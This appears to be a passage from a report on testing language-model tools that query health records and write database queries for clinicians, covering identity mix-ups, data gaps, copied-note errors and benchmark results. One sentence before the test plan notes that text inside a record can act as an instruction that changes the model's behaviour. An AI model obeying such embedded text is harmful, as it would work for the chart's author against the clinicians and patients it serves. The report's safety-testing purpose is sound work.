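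Bad design is harder to place in Singh and Sittig's framework. Koppel (2015), in *The health information technology safety framework*, objected that they wrote about software that malfunctions, is unavailable or is misused, but assumed it was otherwise well designed. Singh and Sittig do call for features that people can use effectively and with little potential for harm, but they put this in the same domain as using the software as intended. Koppel saw a contradiction, since a badly designed car is unsafe even when people drive it exactly as its engineers intended.

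The doctor who overlooked the "notes only" setting is an example of this. If the hospital files the event under misuse, it will probably respond with training and leave the setting unchanged for the next doctor. It is safer to treat the event as a design fault until someone shows otherwise.

A hospital also needs written definitions before its staff can sort incidents consistently. When Vuokko and colleagues built their classification of Finnish EHR incidents on this framework, the initial usability category had no description, and some of its contents belonged under documentation. They had to define both categories, then separate information that users found illogical from information that users had to search for.

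### Where along the way the error matters

*Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (Coiera, 2019) describes an information value chain with five steps from software to patient: a user interacts with the software, receives information, changes a decision, and alters the care process, and the patient's outcome changes. In the example, the doctor types the question, reads that the patient has had no anticoagulant, decides to go ahead without delay, and inserts the needle, and the patient bleeds. Fewer events occur at each step than at the one before, because many answers change no decision and many changed decisions don't affect the patient's outcome.

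Coiera gives each step a probability, the share of events that reach it from the step before, and a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much people value reaching it. The expected utility of a step is its utility multiplied by all the probabilities up to that point. In one example, software gave cardiac rehabilitation teams feedback on the quality of their care. Of 1,000 quality indicators, 614 showed a problem. The teams chose 379 of these for action but acted on only 31, and no patient outcomes changed. The expected utility was 0.55 when teams received the information and about 0.03 when care changed (0.92 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.62 × 0.08). Coiera concluded that a better tool would not have helped, because the teams could not carry out their decisions.

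A hospital could make similar counts for its query tool: questions about anticoagulants, wrong answers among them, procedures that followed a wrong answer, and bleeds. The usage figures hospitals have published so far describe only the first step. Coiera warns against inferring better outcomes from heavy use. Bowden and Coiera reviewed 22 studies of clinicians using older systems to look up shared records in emergency and other unplanned care, and found none that measured the effect on the quality or safety of care.

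The chain also helps in judging whether an answer was worth having. In Coiera's account, information has no value if it changes no decision, and it can have negative value if obtaining it brings costs but no useful decision. By the same reasoning, the wrong answer about enoxaparin is worse than no answer if the doctor would otherwise have opened the dose log.

Coiera acknowledges that the chain shows where a problem occurs but not why. If counts showed that many doctors went ahead after wrong answers, the hospital would still need the eight dimensions to find out the reason.

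### To a bleed, or to a near miss

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a pathway to harm specific to AI in healthcare. The pathway starts with an upstream vulnerability, followed by the AI's behavior, the human response, the resulting decision and the downstream harm. Each stage has a gate, where a named person checks for trouble and can act on it.

If the cause was the incomplete drug list, the upstream vulnerability existed before the doctor typed anything. A pharmacist could have found it before launch by comparing the list with the hospital's stock, and under Sebin and Karaman Sebin's scheme the data's owner would delay the launch until someone had corrected the list.

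If nobody checks, the vulnerability leads the AI to omit information without any sign of doubt. A more careful tool might reply that it found no warfarin or anticoagulant tablets and did not check injections. The doctor would then know to look for injections elsewhere.

The next step is the human response, in which the doctor can accept the answer, question it, set it aside or check it against the record. A colleague could also step in, such as a nurse who remembers the injection while helping the patient into position. If the team postpones the procedure, the event is a near miss. Otherwise the doctor acts on the wrong answer and inserts the needle, and the patient may or may not bleed.

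Even then, what staff do next affects how badly the patient is hurt. *From emergence to recoverability*, which sets out a theory of health IT risk, emphasizes how long a problem stays hidden and whether people can still recover from it. If a nurse notices the enoxaparin entry an hour after the procedure, the team can watch the patient's legs for weakness and order an urgent scan. If no one connects the weakness with bleeding until the next day, surgery may come too late to restore movement.

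The pathway also covers correct answers that lead to harm. The tool might correctly report that the patient received heparin, another anticoagulant, when a nurse had used only a tiny amount to flush a drip line. A doctor who suspects meningitis might then delay the lumbar puncture, which could harm the patient.

Evidence from Kenya shows why the stages need separate measurement, although the language model there advised clinicians rather than querying records. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an evaluation in 16 primary-care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators linked no serious adverse events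 to the tool.

Counting only harmful outputs would have made this tool look dangerous, while the trial by itself would not have revealed the bad advice that clinicians wrote into the notes. That advice may still have caused harm that the trial did not detect, because benefits in other encounters could have offset it and some injuries take longer than 14 days to appear.

### Which framework for which job

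| Job | Framework | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible causes, before launch or after an incident | Eight dimensions | No order of importance |
| Deciding who must fix a problem and what to measure | Health IT Safety framework | Bad design can pass for misuse |
| Finding the step where a benefit or an error stops | Information value chain | Does not explain why it stops |
| Setting checks, owners and stopping rules for an AI tool | Five-stage pathway | No prospective validation |

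A sensible order for a new query tool is to collect causes with the eight dimensions, then follow each serious one along the five-stage pathway. The value chain becomes more useful after launch, when there are events to count. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* already combines methods in this way, using incident reports, existing classifications, workflow analysis and themes that emerge from the reports.

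### What free questions change

A fixed screen of recent doses shows the same fields in the same order for every patient. A hospital can test the screen on sample patients and expect the results to hold until someone changes the software or its data, but it learns less from testing a free-text question.

One correct reply in testing proves little because the output varies. *NAIL-G*, a framework for teaching nurses about AI, lists hallucinations and non-deterministic outputs among the risks that generative AI adds to those it shares with EHRs. "Non-deterministic" means that the same input can produce different replies. The doctor's wording matters too, since "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" may lead the software to different passages. Testers therefore need to repeat important questions in several wordings.

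Gaps in the data also become harder to see. On the fixed screen, a stalled connection would leave visible signs, such as a last entry at six the previous evening and empty boxes overnight. A doctor who knows that the patient is due an injection every evening might notice the blank. The tool can instead report that the patient had no anticoagulant, in the same words it would use if that were true. To make the gap visible again, the software has to check how recent its data are and either report the gap or decline to answer.

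Finally, nobody can list all the uses in advance. A dose screen has a known purpose, but clinicians can ask a chat box about anticoagulants, an old allergy, or whether the patient is fit to go home. Clinicians at Saint-Luc already ask their assistant for help with decisions as well as for facts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin advise hospitals to set acceptable error rates according to the intended use, but a hospital cannot do this for a use no one has thought of. It can at least list the questions where a wrong answer could injure someone within hours, test those most thoroughly, and read the logs for unexpected questions.

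Fixed screens also have serious faults. Koppel's examples include menus that span several screens, pop-ups that cover the medication list, and related data three screens apart. A doctor could miss the enoxaparin on such a screen, and a query tool that found it could help prevent the bleed.

### Do the frameworks prevent harm?

These frameworks produce long lists of possible causes but little guidance on where to start. A team with two weeks before launch cannot investigate them all. The anticoagulant example has already yielded at least eight, and Sittig and Singh's model does not show whether a stalled connection is more likely than an incomplete drug list.

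There is also little evidence that using a framework protects patients. Singh and colleagues planned to have experts and likely users judge whether the SAFER items were important, clear and useful, but put "true validation testing" outside the project's scope. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe their controls as testable safeguards, not a validated standard. They also cite a 2026 review of 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organizations, which found that many had limited use in practice.

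Koppel goes further and argues that a framework can do harm by making people feel they are dealing with a problem when they are not. He praises Singh and Sittig's table of sociotechnical dimensions but thinks they rely too much on error reports when most errors are unknown. He points out that investigators can examine the wreckage after a plane crash, but people seldom notice a medication error in a patient who was already sick and stays sick. Paralysis after a lumbar puncture would draw attention, but slightly heavier bleeding after a minor operation would look like an ordinary complication.

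A team must list hazards before it can rank them by likelihood and severity, and the ranking depends on local facts. A hospital that gives most anticoagulants by injection faces more risk from the incomplete drug list than one that uses mainly tablets. Incident research helps a little with ranking, since the multi-framework study reports that human-related problems often lead to worse outcomes than technical failures alone, though reporting habits may explain part of that pattern.

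Koppel's point about unknown errors is weaker for query tools than for the EHRs he was writing about. A hospital can take 200 patients whose anticoagulant doses a pharmacist has already confirmed, ask the tool the doctor's question about each of them, and count the wrong answers without waiting for anyone to report them. This test will not show what doctors do with the wrong answers or find a dose that nobody recorded.

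A substantial part of the objection remains. As Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede, there is limited evidence that this kind of governance reduces patient harm, so a completed checklist should not count as evidence that a tool is safe. Hospitals also depend on their vendors for much of the information they would need to complete a checklist, and Koppel complained that vendors kept their lists of known bugs secret and barred customers from sharing screenshots.

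He wanted the industry to fix design and data exchange first instead of waiting for error reports. In the anticoagulant case, his priorities suggest displaying with every answer which records the software searched, which drugs it looked for and the time of the latest entry. The doctor could then spot a stalled connection, a wrong menu setting or an incomplete drug list without anyone having to decide beforehand which was most likely, but would still miss the nurse's unlogged injection.

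## Checking that the right patient's complete record reaches the model

In the lumbar puncture example, a stalled connection, a menu left set to notes only, or an injection nobody logged would each lead to a wrong answer even if the language model made no mistake. These failures are easier to test for than errors in the model's writing, because a tester can compare the data sent to the model with the chart. This comparison requires a stored copy of the model's input for each question, which a hospital should ask its vendor or engineers to provide.

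### Finding the right patient

According to Stanford HAI, ChatEHR identifies the patient from the open chart and also picks up the clinician's login. With ChatGPT's link to Epic, the clinician may have to type the patient's record number or full name, as in OpenAI's sample prompts.

A full name is a poor identifier in a large hospital. Oracle's *Get a list of patients*, the manual page for the patient search in its record software, lists an error code for searches that match more than 1,000 people. Adding a date of birth helps but does not always narrow the search to one patient. In *Get/Patient Search*, a post on Oracle's forum, Spruill (2026) asked about searches by surname, first name and date of birth that return several patients.

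One person may also have several records. HL7's *Interoperable Digital Identity and Patient Matching*, guidance from the organization that publishes FHIR, advises that software treat linked records as one candidate when searching for a patient. A tool that opened only one of five linked records would find the right patient but retrieve only part of their history.

Some tools let the language model write its own FHIR requests, and the model can then mishandle the patient lookup. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve by writing rules for themselves, includes a rule that an agent in a simulated record system must first look up the record number, read the internal ID that the system returns, and use only that ID afterward. The rule guards against requesting data before the lookup has finished and against using the record number, or just its digits, as the internal ID. In a real system,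 those digits might match another patient's ID. Ordinary code can do the lookup the same way every time, so there is little reason to leave it to the model.

A failed search can also look like an empty chart. A developer in the forum thread *Connecting to Cerner FHIR Endpoints* reported that when a patient search includes too few details, Epic returns an empty result without running the search. A tool that passed this on as "no records found" would mislead the clinician.

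An answer about the wrong patient may include an age or diagnosis that does not fit the patient being treated. A doctor who has looked after that patient for a week might notice, but one meeting the patient for the first time probably would not.

### Wrong-patient orders as a precedent

The closest measured precedent is the wrong-patient order, in which a clinician orders a drug or test for someone other than the intended patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) counted these errors with a "retract-and-reorder" measure, a database query that finds orders a clinician placed for one patient, cancelled within 10 minutes, and placed again for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. When the researchers checked 223 such events with the clinicians, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders.

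The measure gave an estimate of 5,246 wrong-patient orders at four hospitals in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders, with one in six clinicians placing such an order and one in 37 inpatients having such an order placed for them. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measure identified 11,537 events among 21.4 million orders at a large New York health system in 2018, or about 54 per 100,000. All of these figures exclude errors the clinician never noticed.

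Adelman's team then ran a randomized trial of two identity checks with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One check displayed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click. It cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%. The other required clinicians to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering, and cut the odds by 40%.

Other remedies have had mixed results. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), a trial with 3,356 clinicians, those who could open only one chart at a time placed wrong-patient orders in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions, compared with 88.0 for those who could open four. This is limited evidence against the restriction, because clinicians who could open four charts had only one open in two-thirds of their sessions. Photographs look more promising, though the evidence is observational.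 *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event at children's hospitals when the chart had a photo of the patient.

These errors can also occur with tools that take the patient from the open chart, since the clinician may have the wrong chart open. If clinicians asked questions about the wrong patient as often as they ordered for the wrong patient, the 23,000 ChatEHR sessions in the first three months would include about 13 such mistakes, but nobody knows whether the rates are similar. A pharmacist or nurse may catch a wrong-patient order, but often only the clinician who asked the question sees the answer. A tool that also accepts typed names adds the risk of lookup errors.

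A hospital could adapt the measure to its query logs by looking for clinicians who ask a question in one chart, leave quickly, and ask it again in another. This would produce many false alarms, because a doctor on a ward round may ask the same question about every patient. The hospital would have to phone a sample of the flagged clinicians to find out how many had made a mistake. It could start with wards and emergency departments. In the trial that limited open charts, wrong-patient orders occurred in about 185 of every 100,000 sessions on the wards and 160 in emergency departments, but only 8 in outpatient clinics.

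### What the software leaves out

Even when the right patient is selected, the model may receive only part of the chart. ChatEHR users choose which data types to include. Shah and colleagues report that about a third of sessions used all seven available types, and just over half included records from outside hospitals. The published list of types includes medication orders but does not mention the log of doses given, which may be needed to answer a question about anticoagulants.

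In one case from the ChatEHR pilot, pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis in another institution's records, which led them to a definitive diagnosis. Without those records, the tool might have given a fluent summary that lacked the earlier diagnosis.

Other gaps come from how the hospital connects the tool. With ChatGPT, the model can read only the kinds of FHIR data that the hospital's Epic team has approved. Some information may not exist in FHIR format. At Stanford, referral records and organ transplant information arrive in other formats, so a tool that read only FHIR would miss them. ChatEHR processes them separately. Scanned documents are another likely gap, and users at Stanford expected them as soon as outside records were added.

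Access permissions can hide information without showing that anything was hidden. FHIR has 15 codes for why a value is missing, but software that hides a value for privacy reasons may not be allowed to give the real reason. HL7 changed its guidance for US systems to say that software can code a hidden mandatory value as "unknown" and should avoid the code "masked", because "masked" may reveal more than the reader is entitled to know. This protects the patient, but a query tool then cannot distinguish a hidden value from one that nobody knows. Haas (2021), in *missing data vs hidden data in US Core*, raised the problem with other FHIR developers. One of them, Lloyd McKenzie, suggested a warning that some results "MAY have been suppressed due to lack of permission to access". If a tool showed this warning to everyone with restricted access, it would not reveal whether a particular patient had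 a hidden result. However, clinicians may stop reading a warning that appears every time.

Requests can also fail partway. ChatEHR splits the work into parallel calls for areas such as medicines, laboratory results and procedures. If only the call for medicines times out, a badly designed tool could write a normal-looking answer that leaves out the patient's medicines. The risk is probably highest for the sickest patients. For complex records, assembling the data takes over 95% of ChatEHR's response time, so a time limit would affect those records first. Stanford logs errors and timeouts, but the clinician needs to see them too.

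ChatEHR's data service caches frequently requested data, meaning it keeps copies to save time. Any tool that does this could show outdated results, such as this morning's potassium level after the laboratory has filed a new one. The error would be hard to spot because the old value is real and belongs to the right patient.

### Records too long to read at once

One patient's raw FHIR data can run to 800,000 lines, according to *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a study of how data formats affect models. About two-thirds of ChatEHR's queries involved 120,000 tokens or more. Software can handle a long record by leaving parts out or splitting it up, but either method can cause errors.

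*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary tool that left out parts of the record because it could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Ten physicians at UC San Diego tested the tool, which was built into Epic, in 2024. Of 147 summaries with written comments, 27 drew complaints about technical limits, mostly the token limit. One physician wrote that the limit had "restricted summary to only 2 notes". The tool used a GPT-4 model from March 2023, and current models can read far more at once, so hospitals should see this fault less often. The paper's warning that missing information is harder to detect than invented information still applies.

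Splitting a long record into chunks avoids cutting any of it off, but can separate facts that belong together. Suppose a cardiologist started a patient on apixaban, an anticoagulant, and a surgeon stopped it two years later. If the two notes fall in different chunks, one chunk will suggest that the patient takes apixaban and the other that the patient doesn't. The software then has to use the dates to combine the partial answers correctly. A tester should place the two notes far apart in a long record and ask whether the patient takes the drug.

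### "Not found" and "did not happen"

These gaps are most dangerous when a clinician asks a question to rule something out, because the model may answer "no" when it should answer that it found nothing in the data it received.

According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), a "no" is justified when the evidence covers everything the question asks about and is complete for whatever it covers. Suppose the lumbar puncture patient came to the hospital 20 hours ago, and the dose log is complete and shows no anticoagulant. The log justifies "none given here in the last 20 hours" but not "none in the last 48 hours", because nothing covers the 28 hours before admission, when the patient may have taken a tablet at home.

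The researchers tested three models on 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and the same facts, but the evidence covered the whole question in only one of them. When the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these figures to 27%, 13% and 45%. Telling Qwen to choose "unknown" when in doubt cut its false "no" answers further, to 13%, but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

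The models did worst when nothing stated that the evidence was partial and only the type of source showed it. In those cases they correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time, even when the prompt stated the rule. This is close to the situation in a hospital, where a list of recent notes has no label saying what is missing. But the models were small and the examples did not come from patient charts, so these figures don't estimate the error rate of a hospital's own tool.

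Even with a patient's full history, models sometimes answer questions that the history cannot answer. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 such questions, asked about dialogues based on hospital records. Four models answered 9% to 30% of them when given the full history and 1% to 12% when given only the last visit. A shorter history reduces these answers but also leaves out more facts, so a hospital cannot fix the fault just by changing the time range.

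A tool can instead keep "no" and "not documented" as separate answers throughout. The instructions in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) allow "no" only when a note explicitly rules something out, and require "not documented" when the note doesn't mention it. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, recommends that ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether the documented facts are enough to answer the question, and that the tool assume the higher risk if nobody can obtain the missing information. Before a lumbar puncture, for example, the team would treat the patient as possibly anticoagulated until someone had checked.

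Code should probably describe the coverage too. When Min and colleagues had models describe what the evidence covered before answering, the first error in 45% to 72% of the wrong answers was in that description. The software already has the dates and data types it loaded and the requests that failed, so it can print them beside the answer. Stanford's standing instructions to ChatEHR leave more of this to the model. They tell it to explain that missing information may be absent from the data or outside the selected time range, but they do not mention data types that the user left out.

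### Errors already in the record

A complete record can still be wrong, because clinicians often write a daily note by copying the previous day's and don't always update it enough. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Half of the text in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) was copied. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with laboratory results, imaging reports, orders and dose logs, and found 521 errors in 149 of them (86%).

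Most were omissions (320), such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. In another 143, the note contradicted the record. One note stated that the team was "holding quetiapine", a sedating antipsychotic, but the dose log showed the patient was still getting it. The remaining 58 described situations that had passed. These figures come from one reviewer and one unit, and they cover only copied text.

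Copied text creates two problems for a query tool. A note may contain facts older than its date, so sorting by date does not guarantee a current answer. A mistake that doctors copied for five days also appears five times, which could make it look well supported, while the correct entry appears once in the dose log. The medicine list can be out of date for similar reasons. A tool should therefore prefer the dose log for questions about what a patient received, and report any conflict with the notes.

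Copying can also bring another patient's facts into the chart. In the study *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians described pasting text into the wrong chart as one of the risks. Checking the patient's identity when a clinician asks a question would not catch this error. AI software that drafts notes from a recorded conversation may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found a reduction in emergency departments but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

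Models do not reliably detect false statements in a chart. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models real discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted by doctors. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the inserted advice was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted it. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of false claims in discharge notes, compared with 8.9% of those from the discussion site Reddit. Overall rates ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o to more than 60% for the small Gemma-3-4b. All these models are now old.

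The study tested medical advice, whereas a query tool retrieves facts about a patient. If a clinician asks what the discharge letter recommended, "cold milk" is the correct answer, but it becomes dangerous if the tool presents the recommendation as its own. Omar's team offers its dataset as a stress test, and a hospital could use it to check whether answers still name the note and date behind a doubtful claim.

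Text in a record can also act as an instruction to the model and change how it behaves.

### A short test plan

OpenAI tells hospitals to connect to a non-production copy of Epic first and test with synthetic patients, whose records are invented. This approach suits any query tool, because testers can build in a fault and know the right answer in advance.

| Synthetic record | Question | Sign of failure |
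|---|---|---|
| Two patients with the same full name, only one of whom takes warfarin | Does [full name] take a blood thinner? | The tool picks one without asking which |
| A patient with an enoxaparin dose yesterday, then the same record without the dose log | Any anticoagulant in the last 48 hours? | The second answer is a plain "no" |
| An old normal potassium result and a high one filed five minutes ago | What is the latest potassium? | The tool gives the old value |
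| A positive test result that the tester's account cannot open | Has this patient ever tested positive? | "No", with no mention of access limits |
| A very long record with apixaban started in an early note and stopped in a late one | Does the patient take apixaban? | "Yes" |
| A complete record, with the request for medicines forced to time out | What medicines is the patient on? | A normal-looking answer with no error message |
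| A copied note that continues heparin after the dose log shows it stopped | Is the patient on heparin? | "Yes", with no mention of the conflict |

The number of times to run each test case depends on the failure rate the hospital wants to rule out. If all 300 independent runs of a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of runs. To rule out a failure rate of 58 per 100,000, the rate for wrong-patient orders, a hospital would need about 5,200 runs without an error. That many runs is practical for the patient lookup because a program can compare the ID the software used with the correct one.

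Some test cases also need a second run in the live system. OpenAI's setup uses separate connections for testing and production, and the hospital approves the app for each. A medicine list that reached the model in testing may be missing in production because nobody approved that kind of data there.

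## Checking that a question becomes the correct database query

For a question about one patient, a tester can compare the model's input with the chart. A question about a population needs a different check because, in text-to-SQL, the language model writes a database query and usually reads no charts. A wrong query will give a wrong answer even when the database is complete and up to date.

### A list of patients who need a clotting test

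A ward pharmacist might type, "Which patients on warfarin have had no INR for three days?" Warfarin is an anticoagulant whose effect varies from person to person, so clinicians adjust the dose using the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots. If the INR rises unnoticed, the patient may bleed.

In the ward's database, the `medicines` table has a row for each drug a patient takes, and the `results` table has a row for each test. Ten patients on the ward take warfarin, and the tables below show the rows for four of them. The other six, like patient A, had an INR on 9 March. Today is 10 March.

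| patient | drug |
|---|---|
| A | warfarin |
| B | warfarin |
| C | warfarin |
| D | warfarin |

| patient | test | value | taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | INR | 2.4 | 2026-03-09 |
| B | INR | 2.6 | 2026-03-05 |
| C | INR | 3.1 | 2026-03-04 |

A model might write this query:

```sql
SELECT m.patient
FROM medicines AS m
JOIN results AS r ON r.patient = m.patient
WHERE m.drug = 'warfarin' AND r.test = 'INR'
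GROUP BY m.patient
HAVING MAX(r.taken) < '2026-03-07';
```

`JOIN` pairs each row in `medicines` with the rows in `results` for the same patient. `WHERE` keeps only warfarin and INR, `GROUP BY` groups each patient's tests, and `HAVING` keeps the patients whose latest test came before 7 March. The query returns patients B and C.

Patient D also takes warfarin but has never had an INR test. Because `results` has no row for D, `JOIN` drops the patient, and the pharmacist gets a list of two overdue patients that omits D.

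The corrected query looks for the absence of a recent test:

```sql
SELECT m.patient
FROM medicines AS m
WHERE m.drug = 'warfarin'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM results AS r
    WHERE r.patient = m.patient
      AND r.test = 'INR'
      AND r.taken >= '2026-03-07');
```

The inner part searches for an INR taken on or after 7 March, and `NOT EXISTS` keeps the patients who don't have one. This query returns B, C and D. Another repair is `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps D in the combined table with a blank test date. But if a model chooses `LEFT JOIN` and leaves out an extra condition for blanks, the query still loses D, because in SQL comparing a blank with a date is neither true nor false, and the database drops the row.

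*TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving text-to-SQL, distinguishes syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors, in which the query runs but returns the wrong data. Finding a semantic error requires a known correct answer to compare against or a person to check the result.

Comparing a query's result with a known correct answer may not expose the fault. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a set of test cases for detecting semantic errors, includes queries that give the right result only on the data the database happens to hold. The faulty warfarin query also returns the same list as the correct one when every warfarin patient has had at least one INR, so a tester has to add a patient who has never had an INR to the test data.

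### Errors without an error message

The warfarin query can go wrong in other ways. Each error in this table would give the pharmacist a plausible answer and no warning.

| Error | What the query does | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | Reads orders instead of doses given | Patients who have an order but have not had a dose |
| Wrong code or drug name | Searches for "warfarin" when the database lists two patients under the brand name Coumadin | A list that leaves out both, however overdue they are |
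| Wrong time window | Uses the date the laboratory filed the result instead of the date of the blood sample | A patient with an old sample and a late result looks up to date |
| Missing treated as normal | Drops patients with no INR on file | B and C, but not D |
| Wrong denominator | Works out the overdue share using only patients who have an INR on file | 2 of 9 (22%) instead of 3 of 10 (30%) |
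| Unit mix-up | In a search for clotting results above 5, includes prothrombin times, which laboratories report in seconds | Patients with a normal result of 12 seconds on a list of dangerous ones |

Published tests of text-to-SQL contain real examples of most of these errors. Many of the tests use a question set called EHRSQL. To build it, researchers asked more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital what they would want to know from a system that could search EHR tables. The researchers turned the replies into question templates and paired each template with a correct SQL query. They also kept questions the database could not answer. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version with 1,167 test questions, 934 of them answerable. It uses the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public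 database of de-identified hospital records.

In *M3*, Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) connected language models to that database and tested them on 100 of the answerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94 correctly, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model that ran on a laptop, answered 93. At least two reviewers judged each answer, one with technical and one with clinical expertise.

The mistakes were easy to overlook. Asked how many current patients were 60 or older, Claude counted everyone without a recorded death and reported 44, when only one was still in hospital. The small model used a general code for obesity because it had not found the database's specific code for the body mass index in the question. It also looked for a specimen test in the laboratory table when the answer was in the microbiology table. When asked how many days had passed since a patient's stay in the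 discharge lounge, both models counted from the end of the stay, while the reference answer counted from the start. On ten of the 100 questions, at least one model failed, and the reviewers attributed five of those to ambiguous wording.

Other tests give much lower accuracy. In *Robust Clinical Querying with Local LLMs*, Blašković, Tanković and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on MIMICSQL, an older set of questions about hospital records. GPT-4o did best with 66.1%, followed by GPT-5 with 64.6%. A failure could have more than one cause. Text mismatches, as when a query searches for a name the database spells differently, appeared in 86.3% of failures, misread joins in 49.7%, and incorrect use of functions such as counts and averages in only 6.7%. Part of the gap between 66% and 94% may come from scoring, since the M3 reviewers accepted any answer that meant the same as the reference.

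The high figure may not hold for harder questions. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the full MIMIC-IV database, which has about 365,000 patients, 31 tables and more than 500 million records. Models could run a query, look at the result and try again, up to 50 times. The two best of the 12 models in the main comparison, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, each answered about 62% of the questions correctly.

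Kimi-K2.5 scored 85% on questions about one patient and 40% on questions about many patients. According to Qiao and colleagues, small mistakes in matching patients, codes or filters can "silently change the cohort" before the database counts anything. Looking up the wrong medical code caused 28.6% of Kimi-K2.5's failures and 32.1% of GPT-4.1's. The strongest models answered about 62% of questions correctly on a single run, but answered fewer than 53% correctly in all four runs.

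To check the questions, the team also ran three newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 (at two settings), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four runs failed on the same 954 of the 3,915 questions (24%). Experts reviewed 500 of these questions and judged 95% of them valid, so most of the failures were model errors.

These figures do not predict the error rate on a ward. Many of the questions are artificial, such as one about the average number of days between an admission with a certain diagnosis and a later admission that included a particular blood test, and vendors have since released stronger models. The drop in performance between questions about one patient and questions about many is more useful to a hospital, because it suggests that good results on chart questions are weak evidence that a system will handle population queries well.

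### Questions with no correct query

Some questions are unanswerable because the database does not hold the data they need. For example, a ward may not record whether warfarin patients have someone at home to help with their tablets. The safe response to such a question is abstention, meaning that the tool declines to answer and explains why. Other questions are ambiguous and could become several different queries. The answer to "Which warfarin patients are overdue?" depends on how often the ward expects a test, so the tool should ask the user for that interval.

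The M3 team also tested one model, gpt-oss-20B, on 100 of EHRSQL's unanswerable questions. The model declined 69. In 12 cases it ran a valid query on real data but mislabeled the result. For example, when asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients, which the database does not contain, it returned billing event IDs and called them invoice numbers. In 15 cases it answered from general knowledge, for example with a summary of a sedative's side effects. In the other four it asked for clarification or misread the question.

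The 12 mislabelled answers are the most dangerous for a clinician, because the data are real and a quick look at the database would seem to confirm them. The general-knowledge answers count as errors in the benchmark, but a clinician is less likely to mistake them for facts about a patient. The 69% rate is imprecise because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 77%. There is no matching figure for Claude.

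How the unanswerable questions were written also affects the result. Yang et al. (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, showed that simple word patterns could often identify the unanswerable questions in the original EHRSQL. The 2024 version added harder unanswerable questions, including requests for columns that do not exist. A vendor that quotes a high abstention rate should therefore say which version it used.

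In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 unanswerable questions of eight types for a cancer research database and tested Llama 3.3 70B on them. With the best instructions and examples, the model identified nearly all the questions that needed a missing column. It identified only half of those that asked for a value missing from an existing column, and 30% of those that could refer to two or more columns. The model's instructions include the column names, but these don't show what the columns contain. A hospital database may have an INR field but no INRs measured by an outside clinic.

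Clinicians also write vaguer questions than researchers do. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, logged the questions that 21 health professionals asked a tool that could request clarification. Most of them were physicians in the main study, which used GPT-5.4. The tool requested clarification after 40 of the 161 questions (24.8%) that users wrote themselves, but after only one of the 56 (1.8%) that the researchers had written in advance.

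The most common reason for the 42 clarification exchanges was uncertainty about which patients the question covered (35.7%). Another 23.8% concerned how to define a measure. A hospital that tests a tool only with its analysts' carefully worded questions will miss most of this ambiguity. A better test would use questions collected from the wards in their original wording.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

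Simple accuracy treats a wrong answer and a refusal as equally bad. For the 2024 task, the EHRSQL organizers used a reliability score that separates them. A tool earns one point for each correct answer and for each unanswerable question it declines. It earns nothing if it declines a question it could have answered. It loses *c* points for each wrong answer, and any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The score is the average over all the questions:

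RS(*c*) = (questions handled correctly − *c* × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

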